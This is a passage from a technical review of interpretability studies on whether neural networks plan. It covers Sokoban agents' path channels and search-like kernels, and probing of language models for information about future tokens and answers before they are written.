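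At every step, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the agent's memory at the squares of the short route. They also added the probe's direction for movement along the long route at that route's first square, until the agent or the box had taken it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent completed the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates for interventions on each layer, averaged over five trained probes and over five random ones scaled to a similar size.

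| Route and source of the directions | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did much better than the random probes. Arrows decoded after the intervention also tended to follow the long route, which suggests that the agent had adopted a different plan and had not just made a mistake. For the agent's route, the random probes' results had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points at every layer, so some random directions probably worked quite often. This is not very surprising, because there are only two routes and anything that disrupts the short one leaves the long one.

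When the researchers left out the "never" part and inserted only the directions along the long route, success fell much more for the agent's route than for the box's. Much of the effect on the agent's route therefore seems to come from closing the short route, while the box's route seems to depend more on the inserted directions. This makes the 98.8% for the agent's route weaker evidence that the agent carries out an inserted plan than the 80.6% for the box's.

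Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test. They intervened at 24,000 moments in hard levels from the standard collection, where the agent has more at stake than the length of a walk. They also changed the activations more precisely. Instead of adding a fixed direction, they moved the activations h just far enough for the probe's score for the desired answer to reach a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

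Here p is the probe's list of weights for that answer. If the score is already high enough, nothing changes. They set the scores of the other answers to zero.

Editing box directions changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many failures were pushes that would obviously have ruined the level. The success rate was 82.5% when the researchers counted any case in which the agent followed one of the three alternative directions without such a mistake. Editing the agent's own directions succeeded in only 7.1% and 20.7% of cases on the same two measures, which seems to contradict the results of Bush and colleagues.

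The levels probably explain most of the difference. The agent's route was the only thing left to decide in the handmade levels, whereas in a real level the planned pushes largely determine where the agent has to walk, so editing only the walk leaves those pushes unchanged. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same in their own handmade levels, where the agent's directions worked when two paths were equally good, but box directions guided it more effectively when it had many ways to go.

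Together, the two sets of experiments meet the third condition, that plans influence action. The evidence is strongest for box routes. The map of possible squares imagined above could not explain these results, because the edits change where one particular box goes.

### The blocked corridor

The edits made the agent play worse in the two-route levels. Bush and colleagues also built levels where a good edit should make it play better. In these levels, a corridor has a target at its entrance and, at its far end, a box next to another target. A second box stands beside the entrance. Pushing it onto the entrance target earns a point immediately but permanently shuts the agent out of the corridor, so the agent should push it out of the way instead.

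They first varied the length of the corridor between 2 and 14 squares. With 2 squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting. It needed two thinking steps to do so with 10 squares and three with 14. The decoded arrows show that longer corridors take more steps because the planned path grows backward from the far end while the agent waits, and the planned push changes when the path reaches the entrance. A rule about which squares are dangerous could also take longer to apply along a longer corridor, so the success rates alone would not show that the agent plans.

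The researchers then took 200 corridor levels of varying length, none of which the agent solved without thinking steps. They edited the agent's memory only at the corridor entrance, adding the direction that means the agent will later step into the corridor. At layer 2, this was often enough to make the agent push the box out of the way and solve the level, although they had not edited the memory at the box's square. Editing the box's planned direction instead did no better than random at layer 2 but worked well at layer 3.

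This is the clearest case of look-ahead in the study, because the edit inserted information about a later step and an earlier action changed to fit it. Random damage would not normally help an agent solve levels it otherwise fails. Based on the difference between layers, Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between planned steps at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, and updates the boxes' routes at layer 3.

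### Plans and thinking time during training

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it solved with five thinking steps but not without them. The better the probes could read the two kinds of arrow, the more the agent gained from thinking steps. It began to benefit reliably only once the arrows in its final layer were fairly accurate. Copies that could improve their plans during thinking steps also tended to solve more levels because of them.

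Many abilities improve early in training, so two of them improving together is weak evidence that one depends on the other. The result does rule out the possibility that the agent was benefiting from extra time long before it had anything like a plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues tracked their agent over a longer training run. Most of the benefit from thinking time appeared in the first 70 million steps. On hard levels it then grew a little more and stabilised, but on medium levels it slowly declined after 200 million steps. They speculate that the network had become better at deciding when to pause, so forced waiting helped less.

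### Does the agent evaluate its plans?

The second condition is that the agent judges plans by their predicted consequences. Bush and colleagues rely mainly on examples to show this. In one, the decoded plan first takes a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The agent could not get behind the box to push it round the bend, and the box would block the agent from another part of the level. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that works replaces this one. In another example, the plan first sends two boxes to the same target, which is the only one that one of them can reach. The plan then changes to send the other box to a different target.

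The researchers show five cases of each kind, all from levels they designed by hand to make the plans easy to read. They do not report how often the agent abandons bad routes and how often it abandons good ones. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level where their agent never resolves such a conflict and keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target until time runs out.

Bush and colleagues also changed levels during play. When they placed a wall across a planned route, the agent formed a new route around it in all five examples. This resembles the test one would want, in which a continuation becomes worse and the agent should switch to another. But an agent that rebuilt its map from the current board at every step would also get around the wall, without judging the old plan. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the agent switched in three examples and kept to the old route in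 two. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop working on them.

Even when the researchers removed the agent from the board, its network formed routes from boxes to targets, though it sometimes lost them after many steps. This suggests that the procedure connects boxes with targets whether or not an agent is there to push. The network's evaluation of plans may also be limited, since it formed plans that no agent could carry out.

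The two teams disagree about what to call the procedure. Bush and colleagues describe a search that runs forward from boxes and backward from targets, extends several routes at once and evaluates them. Taufeeque and colleagues say, with low confidence, that their agent does not search. By search they mean generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and picking the one with the highest value. They looked for values attached to individual plans and found none. They also found only a weak relation between the number of thinking steps a level required and the work it took A*, a standard search algorithm.

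Much of this disagreement is about what counts as planning. The definition used here includes revising a single plan, so the remaining question is whether the network drops a route because it has predicted what would go wrong. The best evidence that it does is the conflict between the corridor and the box, where one planned step changes another that would have made the first impossible. But a network could do this with one local rule that prevents a box from resting where the agent needs to walk. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues went on to read the network's actual rules from its weights.

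## How a Sokoban agent builds its plan, read from its weights

Probes can show that an agent's memory contains a map of future pushes, but not how the network computes that map. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the weights of the DRC(3,3) agent that their group had probed a year earlier. They described the work in *Interpreting learned search* (2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. A procedure read from the weights should apply to any level, whereas a plan decoded from activations applies only to one position.

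### One channel for each direction

Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A *channel* is one of these numbers taken across all the squares, so the agent's three layers have 96 channels.

The network's memory has two forms, the cell state and the *hidden state*, which each layer computes from the cell state and passes on. Bush and colleagues probed the cell state, while Taufeeque and colleagues worked with the hidden state because the network depends on it more. When they replaced the cell state with its average values at the start of every step, performance fell by 21%. Doing the same to the hidden state left the agent unable to solve any level.

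The researchers inspected every channel by eye and found that many have a simple meaning. One is active on the squares from which the agent will later push a box down, and another on the squares from which it will push a box right. They call these *path channels*. Neighbouring active squares trace a route, so anyone who knows what each channel represents can read the plan without training a probe. The table shows how they sorted the 96 channels and, for the groups they tested, how often editing the group changed the agent's action as intended.

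| Group | Channels | What the activations encode | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Direction in which a box will leave the square | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Direction in which the agent will leave the square | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Two or more of these directions together | not reported |
| Next action, local | 4 | The next move, marked on the agent's square | 98.9% |
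| Next action, pooled | 4 | The next move, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | not reported |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown | not reported |

Most directions have several channels. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover the steps from about ten to fifty. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times. If the first box will leave the square to the right and the second will later leave it downwards, the short-term channel for "right" is active there and suppresses the short-term channel for "down", while a long-term channel stores the later push. When the first box has gone, the suppression ends and the stored push moves into the short-term channel. The map of arrows therefore includes a rough order of events, which the probes of Bush and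 colleagues could not show because they predicted only the next push from each square.

### Testing the labels

To find which channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues cleared the stored state of one group at a time. They replaced the group's activations with those the network would compute from the previous board alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels could still respond to the position but lost whatever had built up over earlier steps. On medium levels, clearing the 59 path channels (box, agent and combined) cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and clearing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. To control for group size, the researchers also cleared 37 path channels chosen at random, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. Most of the accumulated plan is therefore in the path channels. The 10.5% drop is not negligible, and the researchers suspect that some of the unlabelled channels contain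 heuristics that matter on harder levels.

They then edited channels at 10,000 moments of play to make the agent take a different action. Editing the next-action channels gave almost perfect control, as expected so close to the output. Edits to the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the group's earlier probes. Edits to the agent-movement channels worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probes. The agent-movement channels affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers did not exclude moments when it was pushing one.

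Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes found a representation that predicts the agent's behaviour but does not cause it, because a probe also puts weight on channels that only correlate with the plan. This fits the results for agent movement but is too strong for boxes, where the gap is less than four percentage points, each figure is uncertain by more than two, and editing with probes redirected the agent most of the time.

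The labels are also simplifications. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the current board and the agent's later moves. The correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 66% for box channels, 51% for agent channels and 48% for combined ones. Using only the current board, it was 21%, 13% and 23%. Adding the later moves clearly improves the predictions, but much of what these channels do remains unexplained. Some of the unexplained activity may represent routes the network considered and rejected, which would not appear in the agent's later moves.

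### Extending a route square by square

A DRC layer updates its memory with 3 × 3 grids of weights called *kernels*. Each pair of connected channels has its own kernels, so one can look up how activity in the "down" channel of one layer affects the "down" channel of the next.

The plan begins with kernels that detect the agent, boxes and targets and activate the path channels near them, producing short pieces of route at both ends. *Plan-extension kernels* then lengthen these pieces. If the agent will push a box down off a square, the box will land on the square below, so one kernel extends routes forward from boxes by passing activation in the "down" channel one square down. Another extends routes backward from targets by passing that activation one square up, because a box that has to continue down from a square may have arrived there from the square above. Weaker kernels add turns by passing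 activation between channels for different directions.

Let D(r, c) be the activation for "push down" on the square in row r, counted from the top, and column c, and let R(r, c) be the activation for "push right". Without the network's gates and other channels, one update of D is roughly

new D(r, c) ≈ a·D(r, c) + b·[D(r−1, c) + D(r+1, c)] + t·[R(r, c−1) + R(r+1, c)] − w·R(r, c)

All four constants are positive, and b is much larger than t, so routes tend to continue straight. The term with b extends a route downwards and upwards. The term with t adds the two possible corners: a box that arrives from the left may turn down, and a box that must go right from the square below may come from above. The last term lets the two directions compete for the same square.

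These kernels encode how a push changes a box's position, although nobody gave the agent the rules in that form. In the abstract of the conference version, Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as "part of a learned transition model". A complete transition model would represent the whole board after any series of pushes, but this network works on each box separately and has no unified representation of future boards.

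Box routes also determine where the agent walks. Some kernels copy the "push down" activations into the agent's "move down" channels, shifted one square up, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down. The agent channels also have their own extension kernels, which connect the agent to the boxes. This supports Bush and colleagues' suspicion that the network plans the boxes' routes first and then adds the walking. The next-action channels then pick out the arrow on the agent's square, and the final block turns it into a move. After the agent moves, other kernels respond to its new position by erasing the arrow it just followed.

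### Two equally good routes

In the paper's main example, a box can reach its target by two equally long routes, down then right or right then down. By the second tick, both routes are visible in the path channels, and the "down" and "right" activations on the box's square are about equal. Over the next few ticks, the kernels extend both routes forward from the box and backward from the target.

On the box's square, the channel for each of the two directions reinforces itself and inhibits the other. The difference then passes through a gate that pushes it towards zero or one, so a small lead grows quickly. The researchers call this *winner-takes-all*. By the sixth tick, "down" has won on the box's square, and the extension kernels stabilise the rest of its route. "Down" wins because training happened to give its channel slightly stronger self-reinforcement, not because its route is better.

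To test this, the researchers set the kernels that connect the "down" and "right" channels to zero, and both routes stayed active. Only short-term channels compete in this way, so a push planned for much later can remain in a long-term channel.

This counts as search under this report's definition because the network represents two continuations and suppresses one. The evidence is more direct than Cruz's from chess, where the two lines may interact only in the network's last step. In the Sokoban agent, the continuations compete in memory before the agent chooses an action, and the researchers can switch off that competition.

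### Dropping a route that hits a wall

Another level, 20 squares on each side, shows how the network abandons a route. The route grows backward from the target to a junction, where it can continue straight or turn into a side passage. The straight-line kernels are stronger, so the route continues straight, turns a corner further up and runs into a wall.

Walls make one of the network's gates strongly negative, so the path channel becomes negative at the dead end. The kernels that extend routes also spread negative values. The route had grown through the backward kernels, and the forward kernels now carry the negative values back towards the junction. The activation for the straight route weakens there until the route through the side passage replaces it. This new route grows until it meets the one coming from the box, which completes the plan.

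When the researchers forced the activations at the dead end to be positive, the network's planned route went straight through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for similar events, in which a planned square's activation fell by more than half in one step after a neighbouring square's activation had become negative. Forcing the neighbour's activation to be positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as suppressing rival directions and avoiding pushes that would make the level unsolvable. This is plausible, but they did not test it by excluding those cases.

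The examples of Bush and colleagues left open whether the network drops a route because it has predicted what would go wrong. Here it does, because the route fails in the network's memory, and that failure makes the route disappear and an alternative replace it. Each kernel applies a rule about neighbouring squares, but together the rules produce a route, detect that it is blocked and produce another. The worked examples of choosing and pruning involve one box at a time, though, so they give less evidence about the harder case in which one box's route blocks another box.

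### What makes a route strong

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no values attached to individual plans. They now argue that the path activations largely serve as a *value function*, the component of a search program that estimates how good an option is. Positive activation from targets and negative activation from obstacles spread along each route, and the network chooses the route with the stronger activation. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they call this "sort of a value function". They also call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that itself searches for options that score well on an internal objective.

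The caution is justified, because the activations do not measure the reward the agent was trained on. The agent loses points for every step, so a longer route should have a lower value. To test this, the researchers built a level with a route of 13 squares and one of 7, and wrote both into the agent's starting memory with two squares missing from each. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which reached the target with higher activation. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one.

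The network therefore favours the route that connects first. In ordinary play this is usually the shorter one, because all routes grow at about the same speed. The agent evaluates its plans, as the definition of planning requires, but crudely. It detects blocked routes and favours those that connect quickly, without estimating how long each would be.

### Larger boards

The agent fails on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15 because its path activations get weaker as a route grows, and on large boards they die out after 10 to 15 squares. The training boards measured 10 × 10 including the outer walls, so training never required kernels strong enough for longer routes.

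If this is right, stronger kernels should carry routes further. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2 and changed nothing else. The agent then solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. It also solved a 40 × 40 version of the dead-end level, which it had previously failed at 30 × 30. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 × 40 level as 1.4, but the appendix that documents the experiment reports success at 1.2 and failure at 1.4. At 1.4, the plan gets stuck in a loop that the network cannot prune, and activations elsewhere change chaotically from step to step.

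This is good evidence for the researchers' account, which they used to identify what was wrong and roughly which weights to change. However, scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than scaling all the kernels that maintain the hidden state. If the path channels did all the extending, we would expect the narrower change to be enough. The researchers tested the method on a few level designs that they scaled up, and they do not report a solve rate for a varied set of large levels.

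### Other training runs, and what is still missing

To check whether their findings were an accident of one network's training, the researchers trained four more DRC(3,3) agents from different random starting weights. They labelled the channels automatically, by checking how well each one predicted future moves in a given direction. On the original agent, this method reproduced their own labels for box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%, so its counts are approximate. They found 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels in each new network, and every network had both short-term and long-term channels. The averaged kernels extended routes forward and backward in every network, and in most of them rival directions also suppressed each other.

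In the original agent, the winner-takes-all pattern appeared after about 19 million of the two billion training steps. The researchers describe a rapid transition, which they measure with

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and "cross" the average weight between different directions. This score equals exactly +1 as soon as "self" is positive and "cross" is negative, however small both are. Part of the abruptness therefore comes from the measure, and the weights themselves continued to grow for the rest of training.

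Much of the network is still unexplained. Twenty-one channels remain unlabelled, and the researchers do not know how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another. Sometimes moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The clean kernel patterns are also averages. Many of the individual kernels connecting one "push down" channel to another show the idealised pattern, but most do not.

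The DRC is also unusually well suited to this procedure because its memory mirrors the board, which makes a rule such as "continue the route on the next square" easy to learn and to recognise. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer or an LSTM without this layout might learn something different.

### Other networks

Negative values also seem to spread from dead ends in an earlier network, described in *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about the work that led to the Sokoban studies. The author trained the network on 9 × 9 mazes, using examples with the correct path marked, and then gave it a 33 × 33 maze. Plots of its output over 40 rounds of computation suggest that positive values spread from the start and the goal, and negative values from dead ends. At an intersection, the spreading seems to stop until only one branch is unresolved. The author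 inferred this from the plots and did not test it with an intervention. Only one path connects any two points in these mazes, so the network can eliminate dead ends without comparing routes.

Bush and colleagues also probed and steered several other agents, including two DRCs. One had a single layer and ran nine ticks per step, and the other had nine layers and ran one tick. After 100 million training steps, the single-layer agent solved 84.9% of new levels and the nine-layer agent solved 94.2%. Probes could read plans in both, and steering with the trained probes changed the agents' routes more reliably than steering with random directions. Five thinking steps helped the single-layer agent solve only 0.8% more medium levels, compared with 5.3% for the nine-layer agent.

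The nine-layer agent has no extra ticks, so it is closer to an ordinary recurrent network. Probes could read its box routes in layers 6 to 8. They were slightly more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but steering the routes worked much better at layer 6.

Bush and colleagues also trained a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers and tried to change its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues had decoded box routes in the same kind of network, which has no memory. Probes for box directions improved until about block 10 and probes for the agent's own path until about block 16, which suggests that this network also works out how to push the boxes before it works out where to walk.

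Steering the ResNet worked very well at the first block on both kinds of two-route level, although the probes were less accurate there than in later blocks. The probes' directions had to be added at four times their usual strength. Bush and colleagues suggest that the first block drafts a plan that later blocks refine, so a change at the start carries through. They decoded the developing plan in four levels, and the network had a working plan by block 10 in two of them. They call these results preliminary, and nobody has yet explained the ResNet's procedure from its weights. The ResNet also keeps the board's layout through all 24 blocks, so it is a better test of whether planning needs memory than of whether it needs a grid.

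The weakest evidence comes from Mini PacMan, a game in which an agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on 13 × 13 mazes and first looked for the map of the agent's movements that they had found in Sokoban, with little success. Probes did better when they predicted only which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. To also predict the direction of movement, the probes needed activations from neighbouring squares, and the researchers could not tell whether the network stores directions across several squares or not at all.

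The decoded squares often form a path to a pill or to a ghost that the agent can eat, and the path may change substantially from one moment to the next. This makes sense because the ghosts keep moving and the game has no final position to plan for. A fixed horizon of 16 steps therefore probably captures the agent's plan only roughly, which may explain the rather low probe scores. Bush and colleagues report no steering experiments in Mini PacMan, so the results show that the agent's activations contain information about its path, but not that the agent uses this information to choose its moves.

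## Information about future text, and why it is not yet a plan

A Sokoban agent's memory is laid out like the board, so researchers knew where to look for a plan. Text has no such layout, and a language model generates it one token at a time. In each forward pass, the model processes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model picks one token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. The procedure never requires a prediction about any token beyond the next one.

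The activations may still carry information about later tokens. Attention lets each position use what the model computed at earlier positions. Training optimizes predictions across the whole text, so it strengthens a computation at the tenth token if that computation improves the prediction at the thirtieth. A model can therefore learn to compute information that helps predict later text, but this need not involve a plan.

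### Decoding the next few tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how much the activations at a single token reveal about the tokens after the next one. They studied GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer language model. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". It predicts "New" from the activations at "in", which might also contain information about "York".

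In their most successful method, the researchers copied the activations at one token and layer into a run on an unrelated ten-token prompt, then let the model continue. They had trained this prompt to bring out as much of the copied information as possible. The method worked best in the middle layers, where it recovered the second token ahead in more than 48% of cases. A bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it, did so in 20.1%.

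The comparison matters because the method, like the bigram model, is given the first token, so it already has "New" when it has to produce "York". The researchers also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy was 95% where GPT-J's confidence in its next token was at least 90%, and 26% where it was below 30%. Many of the successes may therefore be the ends of familiar phrases, which a model can predict without having planned them.

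Information about future text fades quickly with distance. *Where's the Plan?* trained probes on three language models to predict tokens in general text. At every layer, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did about as well as guessing the most common tokens.

### Deliberate and incidental preparation

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two reasons why activations might help with later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help later too. For example, if a model works out that a sentence is about New York to predict one word, it makes that information available for all the following words.

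A probe would find the information in either case, so Wu and colleagues changed the training instead. Let ℓ_j be the prediction error at token j, and θ_i the weights as the model uses them at token i. Ordinary training adjusts the weights according to

Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

where ∇ measures how the error responds to a small change in the weights. The terms with j > i reward computations at one token for reducing errors at later ones. *Myopic training* drops these terms and keeps only j = i. The resulting model can still read its earlier activations, but training never rewarded it for preparing them. If it predicts text as well as an ordinary model, breadcrumbs are enough. Wu and colleagues call any shortfall the *myopia gap*.

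They first built a task in which preparation should pay. At each position n, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has to output

y_n = z_n · [sin(10x_{n−1}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})] + (1 − z_n) · x_n

When the switch is 0, the answer is x_n. When it is 1, the model needs the sines of the previous ten numbers, which are hard to compute all at once. The model would do better to compute each sine when the number arrives and add them up later, even though the current number's sine never helps with the current answer.

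The ordinarily trained transformer learned to pre-cache. After its first layer, probes could read the sine of the current number but not those of earlier numbers, which became readable only after the second layer. The transformer's error, adjusted for how often the switch is on, was between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on p. The myopic model's error was between 0.97 and 1.26, compared with 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. Pre-caching developed even at p = 0.01, where about nine in ten of the stored sines are never needed.

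The results for ordinary text were different. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, from scratch on 4.6 million short texts, with and without the restriction. They measured its error as cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that follows. The error was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions at all had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading the preceding text.

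Another network read the ordinary model's earlier activations but was trained only to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy on the next token to help with later ones.

The gap grew with model size across the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the larger ones. These models had already gone through ordinary training before the myopic phase, so the comparison is less clean than for GPT-2. All the training texts were only 64 tokens long, so training could not reward preparation for anything further ahead. The results don't show how much today's much larger models pre-cache.

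Pre-caching is also not the same as planning. The transformer that stores sines prepares for later outputs, but it has no later choice to represent. Breadcrumbs can include look-ahead. Suppose a model is about to write "an accountant". Representing "accountant" helps it choose "an" over "a" as the next token, so even myopic training could produce that representation. Wu and colleagues' distinction concerns why training produced a piece of information, but whether that information is part of a plan depends on what it does in the model.

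### How far ahead, and along how many paths

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, presented at the conference ICLR in 2026, measured how much a model's activations on a prompt have in common with its activations at later tokens. Instead of using probes, they trained a separate network to compress a large block of activations into one code from a fixed list, while keeping enough information to reconstruct the block roughly. They then counted how often pairs of codes occurred together and calculated the *mutual information*:

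I(A; B) = Σ_{a,b} p(a,b) · log [ p(a,b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Here A is the code for the activations on the prompt in all layers but the last, and B is the code for the last layer's activations at a later token. If knowing one code does not help predict the other, then p(a,b) = p(a) · p(b), and the sum is zero. The researchers divided each result by the largest value in the same experiment, so the numbers show trends within a task but cannot be compared between tasks.

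They applied this to small transformers that they trained themselves. Some learned an artificial language with a strict grammar, and for these the measure fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. Others were given a graph's links in random order and had to write a path of four or six nodes between a fixed start and goal. For these, the measure did not decline steadily. On four-node paths, the prompt activations shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models work backward from the goal, which would match the procedures that other researchers found in networks trained on trees and star graphs.

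The researchers also asked whether a model keeps information about correct answers it does not give. Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy, with no shared intermediate nodes. For graphs that the model solved, they measured the mutual information between the prompt activations and the unused correct path, then divided it by the same measure for the decoy. The table compares this ratio under ordinary training and under training to predict several tokens at once.

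| Path length and training | Unused correct path ÷ decoy | Paths solved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes, next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 nodes, several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 nodes, next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 nodes, several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the activations distinguish the unused solution from the decoy, though only weakly on longer paths. This is some evidence that the models represent more than one continuation, as search requires. But a network that marked every node leading to the goal would also represent both correct paths, without comparing them.

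The model draws on the prompt's activations whenever it writes a later token, so the two sets of activations will share some information even if the model prepared nothing. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. An experiment would have to alter the information about the second path to show that the models use it.

### The next moves in a block-stacking task

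Blocksworld is a classic planning problem about rearranging piles of coloured blocks, one block at a time. Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, gave language models such problems in text form. In one example, white sits on gray, which sits on red, and the goal is to have gray on black. The model has to pick up white and put it on the table before it can move gray. The researchers tested whether the activations already contain "gray" when the model picks up white.

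The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, which then solved 61% and 63% of the hardest problems, those with six blocks and six steps. Using 400 of the solved problems, they trained probes to identify the blocks in later steps. The middle and upper layers contained information about a few of the coming steps, and the probes were less accurate for steps further ahead. The researchers also traced the source of each decision and found that attention drew mainly on the description of the goal and the most recent steps.

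Men and colleagues interpret this as look-ahead, but the probe might have computed the next move or two itself. Each test problem had only one shortest solution, so the starting position and the goal determined every later move, and the activations also encode where the blocks currently are. The researchers blocked the models' attention to earlier steps, which shows how a decision depends on the past, but they did not alter the information about a later move to see whether the current one changed.

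### Reading an answer before it begins

A plan for a whole answer would have to exist before the first word. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small probes on the activations from the prompt alone to predict properties of the response. These included its length, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, the animal a story would introduce, the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, and whether its answer would be right. The probes beat chance on every property, and usually did so on a different dataset too. Within each of four model families, the probes did better on larger models.

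Dong and colleagues define response planning as the ability of probes to make such predictions. They found it by that definition, but the definition is very broad. A person who reads "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" can also guess that the answer will be fairly long. A probe can learn which kinds of question get long answers, even if the model does not set a length in advance. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information influences what the model writes. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how models follow length instructions, similarly treats a correlation between the activations at the first generated token and the final length as evidence of a plan.

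Hanna and Ameisen tested the story example by changing models' activations. They asked models to continue a story with one sentence that introduces a new animal. For Llama-3-8B, their probes predicted the animal about as well as those of Dong and colleagues. They then replaced all the activations at the prompt's last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If these activations determined the animal, the model should have switched to the other one, but it did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change. The information the probes found at that token therefore had little influence on the choice of animal. This does not rule out a plan, because the model might also store its choice at other tokens of the prompt, which the researchers did not replace.

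*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) looked for information about future text at paragraph breaks. It copied the activations at the break into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write. The resulting text scored 0.43 for similarity in meaning to the paragraph the model had originally written. Text written without any information about that paragraph scored 0.20, and text written with its first five tokens scored 0.50. A second method translated the activations into a summary of the coming paragraph, which scored 0.55. Recovering an outline of a whole document from its start worked less well and gave little beyond the general subject.

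The timing of this information also suggests a short horizon. Pochinkov and colleagues had the language model Gemma-2-9B write paragraphs on two different topics and decoded its activations around the break between them. Similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

When a model reasons in writing before answering, how early its answer can be decoded seems to depend on the difficulty of the question. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested the language model Qwen3.5-4B on artificial puzzles that it almost always solved by reasoning in text. Before the reasoning began, their probe predicted the final answer no better than chance. It was still at chance 16 tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, and reached 86% accuracy one token before.

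Han and colleagues then probed the token just before the model mentions a wrong option. One probe identified that option in 97% of cases, but another identified the final answer in only 22%, which is close to chance. Much of what looks like a settled answer may therefore be the word the model is about to write. But with a different model, Qwen3-8B, on general knowledge questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option mentioned. The two experiments differed in several other ways too, so the researchers cannot say what reversed the result.

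*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) looks for a yes-or-no answer in the activations just before the reasoning starts, and uses directions in the activations to steer the answer. Steering can show that the final answer depends on the early activations. Evidence of a plan for the reasoning would also require that the reasoning text change to fit the new answer.

### What a finding has to show

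Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning, much like those of Nainani and colleagues. A representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word (*forward planning*) and must also shape the words that lead up to it (*backward planning*). Both terms refer to the order of words in a text, not the direction of a search through a graph.

Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might prevent it from writing "Austin" later, which would satisfy the first condition. But "is" would probably follow "Texas" whatever the capital was called, so the representation has not influenced the choice of any earlier word. The animal stories have the same problem. One model introduced "a small, curious fox", but many other animals are small and curious. Even if the researchers had managed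 to swap the fox for another animal, the words before it would not have shown that the model had prepared for a fox.

The choice between "a" and "an" does pass this test. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and found transcoder features for "accountant" active before the model wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had chosen it correctly, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had wrongly chosen "a". Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. The interventions had almost no effect on "a", the more common article, which the models tend to write by default.

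Much of the influence of the feature for "accountant" runs through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an". When the researchers changed it while holding all other features fixed, the effects became much weaker. A direct link between "accountant" and "an", which often occur together, therefore does not fully explain the effects.

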